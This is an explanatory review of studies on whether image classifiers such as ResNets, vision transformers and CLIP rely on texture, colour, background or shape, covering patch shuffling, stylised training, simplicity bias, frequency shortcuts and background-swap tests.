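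Other researchers use the same operations but describe the result differently. Kihara and colleagues also shuffled and rotated patches. Their network trained with an event camera lost accuracy faster than the ordinary one as the grid became finer, which they present as evidence that it relies more on object shape. They contrast local texture with global shape, with no separate category for parts of intermediate size. *Analyzing the Dependency of ConvNets on Spatial Information* (2020) uses "patch-wise shuffle" for nearly the opposite operation, which keeps the blocks in place and shuffles the pixels inside each one. With 4×4-pixel blocks on CIFAR-100, a ResNet-50 with this step at its input scored only 4.0 points below the ordinary network. This shuffle destroys fine detail but keeps the layout, so its small effect does not contradict the large losses from moving whole squares.

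Describing cues by size avoids some of this confusion. The standard ResNet-50 performed fairly well when 75-pixel squares remained intact, but not when only 37-pixel squares did. It therefore seems to need structures that fit within the larger squares but not the smaller ones, such as a head or a wheel with its arch. This agrees with the results of Farahat and colleagues. A network can therefore fail the shuffling test even if it doesn't use the object's overall outline.

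### Why patch-only networks succeed on ImageNet

A standard ResNet-50 does poorly on images whose 37-pixel squares have been shuffled, yet BagNet-33, which cannot use any feature wider than 33 pixels, reaches 87.6% top-5 accuracy on ImageNet. These results are compatible because BagNet-33 was tested on intact photographs, and its design had forced it to learn to use each small patch separately.

The ResNet-50 had no such restriction in training. Its late filters cover regions much wider than 37 pixels, so in a shuffled image they receive combinations of fragments that rarely occurred in the training photographs. Their responses may be misleading even when each fragment would be informative by itself, and the final averaging step includes them. Brendel and Bethge made the related point that overlapping receptive fields make it hard to rearrange an image without changing the features an ordinary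 CNN computes from it.

This kind of shuffling would affect even a BagNet, because its patches overlap and many of them would cross a cut. In a 37-pixel square, a 33-pixel patch fits in only 5 of 37 positions in each direction, so about 2% of BagNet-33's patches would remain intact. For BagNet-9, the share would be about 61%. Burgert and colleagues did not include BagNets in their comparison, but testing them would be a useful check. If BagNet-33 also failed on a 6×6 grid, a large loss from shuffling would not prove that a network uses structures larger than the squares.

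### Everyday, medical and aerial images

The balance between the cues also depends on the images. Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50s on five datasets of everyday photographs, five of medical images and five of aerial images. Because the datasets have different numbers of classes, they rescaled accuracy so that guessing counts as 0 and accuracy on the originals as 1:

retained = (A_altered − A_chance) / (A_original − A_chance)

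With ten classes, for example, a fall from 98% to 54% gives (0.54 − 0.10) / (0.98 − 0.10) = 0.5.

On everyday photographs, shuffling reduced accuracy the most, while smoothing and greyscale had little effect. Networks for medical images depended more on colour, which can be diagnostic in stained tissue or skin lesions, although the five datasets varied widely. Greyscale could not affect the chest X-rays, which have no colour. Networks for aerial images relied more on texture than those in the other two domains, and also lost notable accuracy without colour. Shuffling harmed them less than networks for everyday photographs. This makes sense for classes such as farmland, which consist largely of a repeated pattern.

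Training history explains some of the contrast. The networks for four of the everyday datasets were pretrained on ImageNet, whereas those for medical and aerial images were trained from scratch. The everyday networks became more sensitive to the loss of colour and texture when Burgert and colleagues trained them from scratch. When they pretrained the aerial networks on ImageNet, the damage from removing texture or colour shrank by up to 20%, and the damage from shuffling grew by up to 7%. The broad pattern remained in both cases, so the contrast also depends on the images.

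### Smooth regions such as sky

None of these experiments tested sky or open water separately, and the way the operations work suggests that the results for objects may not carry over to them. Swapping squares of clear sky or blurring the sky hardly changes the picture, because the blues are nearly equal. A network that recognised sky by a smooth blue expanse would therefore keep almost all its accuracy after both operations. The method would then suggest that the network relies on neither shape nor texture, even though it may rely on smoothness.

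Removing one cue can also leave cues in the background. Shuffling a photograph of an aeroplane breaks up the wings and fuselage but leaves the same amount of blue. If the network still predicts the correct label, it may have recognised pieces of the aeroplane or responded to the sky. Converting the photograph to greyscale removes the blue but leaves the sky smooth.

Smoothing would remove the fine ripples from choppy water and make it look more like sky, so a classifier could confuse the two only because of the smoothing. Adding a pattern, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did with their noise padding, would be a more informative test for smooth regions than removing one.

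## How training data and training methods produce the preference

The ResNet-50 trained on stylised photographs showed that a CNN's architecture does not determine whether it prefers texture or shape. But the architecture could still make texture easier to learn, so that a CNN uses shape only when texture doesn't help. The preference could also come from the photographs, from the way training crops and alters them, or from a tendency for CNNs to keep using the first feature they learn that works.

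### Learning shape when the labels require it

If convolution made shape hard to learn, a CNN should need more images or more training time to classify by shape than by texture. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) tested this in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, using three sets of images in which shape and texture varied independently. They trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 on each set, once with shapes as labels and once with textures, using between 5% and 100% of the training images.

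The fairest of the three sets uses Navon figures, large letters made of small copies of another letter. An H built from small Ts counts as "H" in the shape task and "T" in the texture task, so the two tasks differ only in scale. Both networks learned the large letters at least as accurately as the small ones, and AlexNet needed fewer images and less training to learn the large ones. However, a small T is as much a local shape as a texture. The result shows that CNNs can learn large contours as easily as small ones, but it does not quite show that they can learn an outline as easily as a texture such as fur.

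Networks that classify images by texture also contain information about shape. Hermann and colleagues passed the cue-conflict images of Geirhos and colleagues through ImageNet-trained networks, then trained linear classifiers to identify each image's shape and texture from the networks' internal responses. Guessing would be correct 6.25% of the time. From AlexNet's convolutional layers, the classifiers identified the shape of 77.9% of images and the texture of 65.6%. From ResNet-50, just before the final averaging step, they identified 66.2% of shapes and 80.9% of textures. Accuracy for shape fell in later layers. These networks evidently compute a good deal about shape that has little effect on their labels.

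### Why random crops favour texture

During training on ImageNet, a network normally sees a different random crop of a photograph each time. The usual procedure chooses a rectangle that covers between 8% and 100% of the picture and resizes it to 224 by 224 pixels. A square crop with 8% of the area is √0.08 = 28% as wide as the picture, so a crop from a photograph of a cat may show nothing but fur, and the network is still trained to answer "cat". If all sizes between 8% and 100% are equally likely, (50 − 8) / 92 = 46% of crops cover less than half the picture. Many crops cut off most of the cat's outline but still show fur, which makes fur the more reliable cue.

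Hermann and colleagues trained four architectures with either random crops or a fixed crop from the centre. The table gives percentages.

| Network | Shape bias, random crops | Shape bias, centre crops | ImageNet accuracy, random crops | ImageNet accuracy, centre crops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 28.2 | 37.5 | 56.4 | 50.7 |
| VGG-16 | 11.2 | 15.8 | 71.8 | 62.5 |
| ResNet-50 | 19.5 | 28.4 | 76.6 | 70.7 |
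| Inception-ResNet v2 | 23.1 | 27.9 | 80.3 | 77.3 |

Centre crops raised the shape bias of all four networks, but each still preferred texture, so random cropping explains only part of the preference. A network that always sees the same crop of each image also has less varied training data and may overfit, so the loss of accuracy does not prove that ImageNet requires texture.

### Colour distortion, blur and noise

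Hermann and colleagues also altered a random half of the training images. Blur removes fine patterns, noise covers them, and colour distortion makes colour a less reliable cue. Noise had the largest effect of any single alteration, raising ResNet-50's shape bias from 19.5% to 30.7%. Rotating images by quarter turns had no effect on shape bias.

When the alterations were combined, their effects added up. Each row of the next table adds one change to the training in the row above. Shape and texture answers are percentages of all cue-conflict images, and the last column gives accuracy on hand-drawn sketches of the ImageNet classes.

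| Training of the ResNet-50 | Shape bias (%) | Shape answers (%) | Texture answers (%) | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Sketch accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random crops only | 19.5 | 11.7 | 48.4 | 76.6 | 22.4 |
| Colour distortion | 25.8 | 15.3 | 44.2 | 76.9 | 28.1 |
| Blur | 30.7 | 17.2 | 38.8 | 76.8 | 29.0 |
| Noise | 36.1 | 20.1 | 35.5 | 75.9 | 29.8 |
| Crops of at least 64% of the picture | 48.7 | 29.1 | 30.7 | 73.5 | 30.9 |
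| Alterations to 75% of images | 55.2 | 33.3 | 27.1 | 72.0 | 30.4 |
| Three times as much training | 62.2 | 38.3 | 23.3 | 71.1 | 30.5 |

A square crop with 64% of the picture's area is 80% as wide as the picture and always includes the middle 60% in each direction, so it usually keeps much of a central object's outline. The proportion of images that the network classified by shape more than tripled over the whole series, so the ratio that Kim and colleagues criticised does not fully explain the higher shape bias.

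Accuracy on sketches, however, improved almost entirely in the first three steps. The last three raised the shape bias from 36% to 62% but barely improved accuracy on sketches, and they lowered ImageNet accuracy by almost five points. So a network can become much more likely to follow shape when cues conflict without becoming much better at recognising objects from lines alone.

### Training without labels and without convolution

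ImageNet's labels might encourage networks to use texture, for example to tell its many dog breeds apart. To test this, Hermann and colleagues compared ordinary networks with ones whose convolutional layers had learned without class labels. They froze those layers and trained only the later layers to predict ImageNet classes.

One method trained the network to tell how far a photograph had been rotated, a task in which a texture that looks the same in every direction is no help. This raised shape bias from 21.9% to 32.3% in ResNet-50 and from 29.8% to 47.0% in AlexNet. The 17-point gain in AlexNet is larger than any single alteration achieved in ResNet-50, although Hermann and colleagues describe the effects of such training objectives as small. The gain came mainly from fewer texture answers, which fell from 41.2% to 24.3% of images in AlexNet, while shape answers rose only from 17.5% to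 21.6%.

SimCLR trains a network to produce similar representations for differently altered versions of the same photograph. A ResNet-50 trained this way had a shape bias of 37.0%, while an ordinary network trained with labels and the same alterations had a shape bias of 40.4%. SimCLR's higher shape bias therefore seems to come more from the alterations than from the absence of labels.

Replacing convolution made little difference. Hermann and colleagues tested a version of ResNet-50 that uses local attention, which weights neighbouring positions by their content as well as their location. Its shape bias was 20.2%, compared with 23.2% for the ordinary version. Three networks designed to resemble the primate visual system scored 14.9%, 20.3% and 36.7%, so their design did not reliably produce a human-like preference either. Hermann and colleagues conclude that the difference between people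 and CNNs may come mainly from the images they see. Their experiments support this for preferences in cue-conflict images, though an architecture can still set limits, as BagNet's does.

### Which of several predictive features a network keeps

In most photographs, colour, texture and shape all help to predict the label. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, studied what a network retains in this situation. They generated 100,000 images from ten shapes, ten textures and ten colours so they could control how well each feature predicted the label. After training, they measured how accurately a linear classifier could read each feature from the network's later layers.

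When colour and shape both predicted the label perfectly, colour could be decoded almost perfectly from AlexNet's representations, and shape much less well. When shape and texture both predicted the label perfectly, shape was easier to decode than texture. The less preferred feature was sometimes harder to decode than before training, although it also predicted the label perfectly. ResNet-50 showed the same order of preference.

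That order matched what the classifiers could read from untrained networks, where colour was easiest, followed by shape and then texture. It makes sense that colour came first, because even random filters respond differently to red and blue, and later layers don't have to combine their responses. The preference for shape over texture is more surprising, and is further evidence against a built-in preference for texture. However, these were simple shapes with no clutter and no change of pose beyond a rotation, and the outline of a real object such as a cat varies much more between photographs.

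Hermann and Lampinen also tested whether an easy feature can displace a more reliable one. They trained a small network without convolutions on lists of 32 zeros and ones instead of images. The network could compute the easy feature as a weighted sum. The hard feature required an "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two conditions holds and cannot be computed as a single weighted sum. The hard feature matched the label in 90% of cases, but the network preferred the easy feature even when it matched in only 80%.

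### An easy feature that is right 95% of the time

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, call the tendency of training to find simple rules "simplicity bias". Their example is a network that must tell white swans from bears. Classifying by colour is simple but fails on polar bears, while classifying by shape is more complex but almost always right.

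A hypothetical example shows how training could lead a network to rely on colour. In a set of 1,000 photographs, 500 show swans and 500 show bears, but 25 of the swans are black and 25 of the bears are white. The rule "white means swan" classifies 95% of the photographs correctly, while shape classifies all of them correctly. Training usually minimises the loss −log p, where p is the probability the network gives to the right class, so each photograph pushes the network's score towards the right answer with a strength of 1 − p.

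Before training, p is about 0.5 for every photograph, so the total push towards using shape is 1,000 × 0.5 = 500, and the push towards using colour is 950 × 0.5 − 50 × 0.5 = 450. The two pushes are similar, but the network can respond to colour almost at once, whereas filters for shape have to develop over several layers. Suppose the network learns colour first and gives the answer suggested by colour a probability of 0.95.

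- The 950 ordinary animals now push with a total strength of 950 × 0.05 = 47.5.
- The 50 exceptions push with a total strength of 50 × 0.95 = 47.5.

For colour, the two pushes cancel, so training stops changing how the network uses it. For shape, they add up to 95, less than a fifth of the original 500. That may be enough for the network to learn shape eventually. But a large network can also lower its loss by memorising the 50 exceptions from incidental details, as the network trained on Waterbirds apparently did with its rare images. It would then classify nearly all the training photographs correctly, but only about 95% of new ones.

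Shah and colleagues obtained this pattern with artificial data in which each example was a list of 50 numbers. A single cut-off on one number predicted the label 95% of the time. Each of the other 49 predicted it perfectly, but only through seven alternating bands of values. Networks with one or two hidden layers reached 98 to 99.9% accuracy on the training examples and 94 to 95% on new ones. When the researchers shuffled the easy number between examples, accuracy fell to chance, 50%. The networks had not used any of the 49 perfect features, although they reached 100% when trained without the easy one.

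Shah and colleagues tested four CNNs, including ResNet-50, on images with a handwritten digit above a CIFAR-10 photograph. A zero always appeared with a car and a one with a truck. All four CNNs relied entirely on the digit, and swapping the photographs did not change their answers. Given only the photographs, GoogLeNet could tell the cars from the trucks with 95.4% accuracy. The digit was perfectly reliable as well as simple, so the test does not show that a CNN would prefer a simple feature that is less reliable.

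Simplicity bias is harder to apply to ordinary photographs. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, point out that earlier demonstrations used partly artificial datasets because features are easier to define there. Their more rigorous account covers networks with a single hidden layer. Nobody has a comparable measure of whether fur is simpler than the outline of a cat, so simplicity bias is a plausible but unproven explanation for texture and colour shortcuts in ImageNet networks.

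### Shortcuts in image frequencies

Some shortcuts are hard to see because they lie in an image's frequencies. Jo and Bengio (2017), in *Measuring the tendency of CNNs to Learn Surface Statistical Regularities*, removed some frequencies from CIFAR-10 photographs while trying to keep the objects recognisable. One filter removed the high frequencies, which carry fine detail, and kept about 37% of all components. The other removed the same randomly chosen 10% of components from every image. Jo and Bengio trained a 200-layer ResNet on each version of the photographs and tested each network on every version. The table gives error rates in per cent.

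| Training images | Tested on originals | Tested on low frequencies | Tested on random filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | 5.2 | 23.4 | 11.3 |
| Low frequencies | 6.4 | 7.1 | 17.1 |
| Random filter | 6.5 | 34.2 | 5.9 |
| All three | 5.4 | 7.3 | 6.3 |

A network can classify the low-frequency images with an error rate of 7.1%, but the network trained on the originals got 23.4% of them wrong. It had learned to depend on fine detail it didn't need. A 92-layer network had similar gaps, so depth made little difference.

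Jo and Bengio see this as evidence that CNNs learn surface regularities instead of abstract concepts. This claim is stronger than the table supports, because the network trained on the original images still classified more than three quarters of the low-frequency images correctly, and training on all three versions almost closed the gap. Jo and Bengio argue that such training may only teach a network to tolerate those particular filters. They judged by eye that the objects remained recognisable and did not measure human accuracy.

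In *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?*, Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio (2025) looked for small sets of frequencies that are enough for a network to recognise a class. Their method divides the frequencies into blocks, keeps a random 60% of the blocks and measures the network's loss on images reduced to those frequencies. It repeats this with many random selections, keeps the best ones for each class and continues with smaller blocks. After six rounds, about 5% of the frequencies (0.6⁶) remain. A class counts as having a shortcut if the network still recognises more than a chosen share of its images.

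Such classes appeared in two ResNets and in two models that use transformers. The most extreme was "window screen", for which ResNet-18 recognised 66% of the intact images and 94% of those reduced to the selected frequencies. The 94% was measured only on images of window screens, and the network might label almost any image "window screen" after the same filtering, because keeping only a few frequencies can itself produce a regular, grid-like pattern.

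In a smaller test with ten classes, a ResNet-18 recognised 88% of airliners and 76% of container ships from about 5% of the frequencies. For the aeroplanes in CIFAR-10, the selected frequencies produced stripes that correspond to lines in the image, so the sky and the sea may not explain these results.

Networks recognised classes with frequency shortcuts better than other classes in ordinary photographs and in photographs with noise or blur, but worse in cartoons, paintings and toys, which preserve less of the original texture. Wang and colleagues call frequency shortcuts an explicit cause of texture bias, but their comparison cannot establish this because it is between different classes. Any network that used texture, for whatever reason, would recognise classes with a distinctive surface easily in photographs and with difficulty in cartoons.

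### People and CNNs learning new objects

If a preference for shape comes only from experience, it should weaken when a different feature becomes more useful. *Feature blindness* (Malhotra, Dujmović and Bowers, 2022) tested this by teaching people and CNNs five categories of unfamiliar objects. Each object consisted of small coloured patches arranged in five straight segments, whose layout defined its shape. A second feature also identified the category. Depending on the experiment, this was a patch of a certain colour in a certain place, the colour of one segment, the average size of the patches or the colour of the whole object.

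The 25 people in each experiment had 300 training trials with feedback. The CNN was a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and then trained on 2,000 of the new images. Malhotra and colleagues then tested which feature the people and the CNN had learned, using images with only one of the two features and images in which the two features indicated different categories.

When shape and the other feature (patch, segment or size) were both perfectly reliable, people used shape and scored no better than guessing on images with only the other feature. The CNN relied more on the other feature. Malhotra and colleagues then included shape in only 80% of the training images but kept the other feature in all of them. People still relied on shape and ignored the more reliable feature, whereas the CNN now relied almost entirely on it.

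The colour of the whole object was the exception. Thirteen of the 25 people relied on it when it was as reliable as shape, and 18 did when it was more reliable than shape. People evidently use more than shape, and they easily notice the colour of a whole object.

The researchers repeated the experiment with a ResNet-50 trained on stylised photographs, which encourage reliance on shape. It used shape more than the ordinary network did, but it also switched to the other feature when that was more reliable. It did so even when they froze all but the last of its 50 layers. The frozen layers must still have carried information about colour, size and position, which the last layer could use when training rewarded it. Training that raises shape bias may therefore change which features a network uses without removing the others, and later training on a new task can reverse the change.

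People's preference for shape seems to have a different source, at least in part. When Malhotra and colleagues removed the consistent shapes, people learned the colour of the whole object with 98.7% accuracy and the size of the patches with 52.4%. But they could not learn the colour of a single segment (21.5%) or the position of a patch (17.5%), where guessing would give 20%. Telling another group which feature to look for, and showing each image for three seconds instead of one, did not help. The CNN learned all four features. Malhotra and colleagues suggest that people cannot keep enough colours and positions in memory to compare them across trials.

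The comparison is somewhat uneven, because the CNN trained on its images until it had learned as much as it could, while people saw a few hundred. The CNN's preference was also not necessarily a mistake, since the feature it used was the better predictor in those images. The experiment does not show whether the CNN used that feature because it was reliable or because it was easy to learn. Shah and colleagues' networks relied on an easy feature even when better ones were available, whereas the feature that Malhotra and colleagues' CNN used was more reliable than shape and may also have been easier to learn.

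## Whether newer training methods and models rely less on colour and texture

Researchers have tried to make classifiers less dependent on colour and texture by changing the training images, retraining part of the network, or replacing CNNs with other kinds of model. "Less dependent" can mean that a network has a higher shape bias, loses less accuracy when a cue is removed or changed, or confuses scenes with similar colours less often. Several methods raise shape bias, and some reduce the accuracy lost when a cue is missing or misleading, but none of the studies below measured confusions between scenes with similar colours.

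### Training on stylised photographs

To make Stylized-ImageNet, Geirhos and colleagues converted every ImageNet photograph once to the style of a painting picked at random from a collection of 79,434. They used AdaIN, a fast form of style transfer, because the slower method behind the cue-conflict images would have taken far too long. The difference in methods also meant that a network trained on Stylized-ImageNet could not do well on the cue-conflict test just by learning the quirks of AdaIN.

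AdaIN passes the photograph and the painting through a CNN and rescales each filter's responses to the photograph so that their mean and spread match those for the painting:

F' = σ_p × (F − μ) / σ + μ_p

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the filter's responses F to the photograph, and μ_p and σ_p are those for the painting. Suppose a filter responds 1, 3, 1, 3 at four positions, so μ is 2 and σ is 1. If μ_p is 5 and σ_p is 2, the new responses are 3, 7, 3, 7. They are still highest at the second and fourth positions, which preserves the layout, but their mean and standard deviation now match the painting's. A second network turns the new responses back into an image.

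Stylising a photograph replaces its textures with ones unrelated to its class. The top-5 accuracy of an ordinary ResNet-50 fell from 92.9% on photographs to 16.4% on stylised ones. A ResNet-50 trained on the stylised images reached 82.6% on ordinary photographs without further training. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that its features carry over well, but the network had started from weights trained on ordinary ImageNet, which must have helped.

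They also trained networks on both kinds of image, and gave one of these, Shape-ResNet, a final round of training on ordinary photographs only. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, later measured the shape bias of all these networks. The table combines their figures with the object detection scores of Geirhos and colleagues, which measure how well a network finds and labels objects in PASCAL VOC. "Corrupted" refers to photographs with noise, blur, fog and similar damage, and "renditions" to art, toys and other depictions. All figures are percentages.

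| Training of the ResNet-50 | Shape bias | ImageNet accuracy | Corrupted | Renditions | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 21.4 | 76.0 | 39.8 | 23.8 | 70.7 |
| Stylised | 81.4 | 60.3 | 38.1 | 26.9 | 70.6 |
| Both | 34.7 | 74.6 | 45.7 | 27.6 | 74.0 |
| Both, then photographs (Shape-ResNet) | 20.5 | 76.8 | 42.3 | 25.6 | 75.1 |

Shape-ResNet has a slightly lower shape bias than the ordinary network but did better on every other measure, so a higher shape bias cannot explain its gains. The network trained only on stylised images had by far the highest shape bias but was no better at detection. It kept 63% of its normal accuracy on corrupted photographs, compared with 52% for the ordinary network, but the network trained on both stylised and ordinary images kept 61% with less than half the shape bias. Stylised images may help mainly as a strong form of data augmentation, a use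 that Geirhos and colleagues suggest.

Another explanation, from Kirichenko and colleagues, is that Shape-ResNet may have learned better shape features while its last layer still gave more weight to texture. In that case, shape did contribute to the gains, but the shape bias score did not reflect it.

In a separate test, Geirhos and colleagues found that the network trained only on stylised images lost less accuracy than the ordinary one under almost every distortion they tried, including noise and low contrast, but blur made it lose more. This is surprising because blur removes fine texture and the network had a shape bias of 81%. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that paintings contain a lot of fine detail and that the network had come to depend on sharp edges. A high shape bias therefore doesn't guarantee that a network stays accurate when texture is removed.

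Doshi and colleagues found a similar result with visual anagrams, pairs of images in which the same 16 pieces form two different animals. Training on stylised images, adversarial training and a method that keeps only the strongest responses in each layer each raised shape bias considerably, but had little or no effect on how many pairs a network solved.

### Retraining the last layer

Kirichenko and colleagues tested whether networks that rely on backgrounds have also learned to recognise the object. They trained a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds in the ordinary way, then replaced its last layer and trained only the new layer on a small set of images in which all four combinations of bird and background were equally common. They repeated the last-layer training with ten random selections of images and averaged the resulting weights.

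Retraining the last layer on a small balanced set raised accuracy in the worst group from 74.9% to 92.9%, while average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2%. The worst-group result is slightly above the 91.4% that Sagawa and colleagues reached with group DRO, even though retraining needs background labels only for the balanced set.

To see why new weights can be enough, suppose a network computes a "waterbird" score as bird evidence + 2 × background evidence, where each kind of evidence is +1 for water and −1 for land. A waterbird on land then scores 1 − 2 = −1, so the network misclassifies it. If retraining changes the weights to 2 and 0.5, the same bird scores 2 − 0.5 = 1.5, and the network classifies it correctly using the same features. Real networks seem to behave much like this on Waterbirds, where Kirichenko and colleagues found that the score for a composite image was close to the sum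 of the scores for the bird alone and the background alone.

They also tested networks on birds against plain grey, without any retraining of the last layer. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent.

| Training images | Tested with backgrounds | Tested on plain grey |
|---|---|---|
| Background unrelated to the label | 91.9 | 94.7 |
| Background matches the label in 95% | 73.8 | 93.7 |
| Background matches the label in all | 38.4 | 94.0 |
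| Birds on plain grey | 75.2 | 95.5 |

A network trained without any images of waterbirds on land misclassified most images with mismatched birds and backgrounds, but it classified the birds almost perfectly when the background was removed. This is good evidence that the network had learned the right features but weighted them poorly.

The network in the last row was trained on grey backgrounds, so it could not have learned any link between birds and backgrounds from those images, yet it also scored only 75.2% in its worst group. Some of the errors that researchers attribute to the Waterbirds shortcut may therefore come from unfamiliar background clutter, or from links the network had learned earlier from ImageNet.

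ImageNet also contains many kinds of bird, so the bird features may have come from pretraining. To address this, Kirichenko and colleagues trained a small ResNet from scratch on images like those of Shah and colleagues, with an easy digit above a harder picture. When the digit matched the label in 95% or 99% of the training images, a new linear classifier could classify the harder picture from the network's features almost as accurately as a network trained on that picture alone. The linear classifier failed only when the digit matched the label in every training image and the harder picture was a photograph of a car or truck. In these tests, therefore, an easy feature suppressed a harder one only under extreme conditions.

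Retraining the last layer was less effective against texture. Retraining that layer of an ordinary ResNet-50 on stylised images raised its shape bias from 21.4% to 34.0%, far below the 81.4% that full training on such images achieved, and lowered its ImageNet accuracy from 76.0% to 65.1%. When both stylised and ordinary images were used, shape bias reached 30.6% and accuracy fell only to 74.5%. The last layer is evidently responsible for part of the preference for texture, but much of it seems to come from the earlier layers.

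*Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) repeated the Waterbirds experiment with almost the same result: accuracy for waterbirds on land rose from 72.9% to 92.6%. But it questions whether such a rise proves that the network no longer uses the background. In a second test, on skin photographs in which a patch was linked to the diagnosis, accuracy on the worst group rose from 64.4% to 85.8%, but accuracy on benign cases without a patch dropped significantly and overall accuracy fell slightly. Retraining may therefore move some errors from one group to another.

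### Vision transformers and models trained with text

A vision transformer cuts an image into patches. In each layer, it uses attention to combine information from any of the patches, however far apart, whereas a convolutional filter combines only neighbouring positions. This might make it easier for a transformer to learn how an object's parts are arranged.

Image-text models such as CLIP and SigLIP usually contain a vision transformer but learn from captions instead of class labels. Training adjusts an image encoder and a text encoder so that they give a picture and its caption similar lists of numbers. To classify a photograph, the model compares it with phrases such as "a photo of a flamingo" and chooses the closest.

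The anagram results of Doshi and colleagues help separate the effect of architecture from that of training. DINOv2, in the third row, learned from images without labels or captions.

| Model | Architecture | Learned from | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Anagram pairs solved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | CNN | labels | 76.1 | 16.7 |
| ViT-B/16 | transformer | labels | 76.4 | 23.6 |
| DINOv2-B/14 | transformer | images only | 84.1 | 61.1 |
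| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | transformer | captions | 75.0 | 77.8 |

The transformer trained on labels solved only five more of the 72 pairs than the CNN. SigLIP, which has a very similar architecture, solved 39 more than that transformer. Training seems to matter much more than the choice between convolution and attention, though it isn't clear which part of the training is responsible. SigLIP learned from far more images than the other transformer, and those images probably included many paintings like the ones in the test.

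Doshi and colleagues then restricted attention in DINOv2 to see how it solved the pairs. When each patch in the middle layers could use only patches up to two steps away, the score dropped sharply. Blocking only those nearby patches made little difference. The ViT-B/16 trained on labels depended less on distant patches than DINOv2 did.

Vision-language models such as LLaVA connect an image encoder to a language model, so they can answer questions about a picture. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024) tested them on cue-conflict images and found that they tended to name the shape. Asking them to name the texture produced more texture answers, so the models had information about both cues, but no prompt fundamentally changed which cue they relied on. In *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026), ordinary image encoders mostly followed texture on similar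 images, while encoders trained with guidance from language followed shape much more often. Both studies measured which cue the models followed when shape and texture conflicted, using images with the problems that Kim and colleagues found, so neither shows that the models would lose less accuracy without texture.

Some newer CNNs do lose less accuracy without texture, as ConvNeXtV2 and the modern ResNet-50 did in the tests of Burgert and colleagues.

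### Animals against unusual backgrounds

CLIP's training images come from the web, where flamingos usually stand in water and polar bears on snow. In *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) built a test called CounterAnimal to check whether CLIP relies on these backgrounds. They collected unedited animal photographs from iNaturalist, a site where people share wildlife observations, and labelled the backgrounds by hand. For each animal, they compared the background on which one CLIP model was most accurate ("easy") with the one on which it was least accurate ("hard"). They kept the 45 classes where accuracy differed by more than five points, which gave 7,174 easy and 5,926 hard photographs.

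That CLIP model recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow and 70.9% on grass. For vultures, accuracy fell from 87.8% in the sky to 41.8% in trees. The table gives averages over all classes for this model (the first row) and four others. LAION and DataComp are collections of web images with captions, and DataComp is more carefully filtered.

| Model | Easy (%) | Hard (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
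| CLIP ViT-B/32, LAION-400M | 67.1 | 37.0 | 30.2 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, LAION-2B | 82.2 | 66.3 | 16.0 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet labels | 81.4 | 66.1 | 15.4 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, DataComp-1B | 89.3 | 79.9 | 9.4 |
| ConvNeXt-L, ImageNet labels | 89.1 | 81.5 | 7.7 |

Wang and colleagues chose the backgrounds based on the first model's mistakes, which exaggerates that model's drop in accuracy. The other models also lost accuracy, so the backgrounds are hard for more than the first model. Larger CLIP models and those trained on filtered data had smaller drops, but adding more unfiltered data did not reliably shrink them.

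Wang and colleagues conclude that ImageNet-trained models are more robust than CLIP on these photographs, but the difference is small between models with similar accuracy on the easy photographs. ResNet-50 and the second CLIP model perform almost identically, and ConvNeXt-L beats the DataComp model by less than two points on the hard photographs. The researchers also selected photographs by looking for backgrounds that confuse CLIP, which favours ImageNet models. It is fairer to conclude that CLIP's training gives no clear protection here.

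Vision-language models had smaller drops but were much less accurate to begin with. LLaVA 1.5's accuracy when choosing from 20 labels fell by a quarter, from 40.1% to 30.1%.

Earlier tests also found that CLIP uses backgrounds. In *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022), it recognised 88.3% of waterbirds on water but 70.1% of those on land. *Spurious Feature Eraser* (2024) tested it on telling spiders from crabs, and it was right for only about 42% of spiders on a beach, where guessing would give 50%. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022) added noise to background features linked to a class, and CLIP's accuracy fell by between 26 and 75 points in the examples listed. CLIP can still be less prone to shortcuts than some alternatives, since *From What to How* (2025) found that it was better than linear classifiers at telling real members of a class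 from images with only a misleading feature.

### Whether the background causes the errors

The easy and hard photographs in CounterAnimal differ in more than their backgrounds. For example, a flamingo in the sky is flying, while one in water is usually standing. CLIP's accuracy fell from 79.7% to 55.5% between these two backgrounds, although both are often blue. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) argues that backgrounds alone cannot explain such gaps. In *Concept Regions Matter*, Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025) tried to measure how much of the gaps backgrounds explain.

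Their method groups image patches that CLIP represents similarly, hides one group at a time, and records how much the match between image and label falls. They then checked whether the areas that mattered most for a wrong answer lay on the animal or on its surroundings. A CLIP ViT-B/16 misclassified 32.1% of the easy photographs and 46.6% of the hard ones. Background errors made up 6.2% of the mistakes on the easy photographs and 7.3% on the hard ones, or about 2.0% and 3.4% of all the photographs in each set. By this count, background errors account for only about 1.4 points of the 14.5-point gap in error rate between the two sets. Most mistakes were confusions between similar animals, such as jaguars and cheetahs.

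This probably understates the influence of the background. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the animal alone gives "jaguar" a score of 10 and "cheetah" a score of 9, and that grass adds 2 to "cheetah". The grass changes the model's answer to "cheetah", but the method would attribute the error to the animal because the animal contributes 9 of the 11 points.

Agarwal and colleagues also ran a better test, which was to change the background behind the same object. They used an image editor to place objects from 33 ImageNet classes on 20 backgrounds each, producing 33,000 images. The same CLIP model's accuracy fell by an average of 23.8 points, with almost no drop for some classes and more than 50 points for others. The editor may also have altered some of the objects, so the background may not account for the whole drop.

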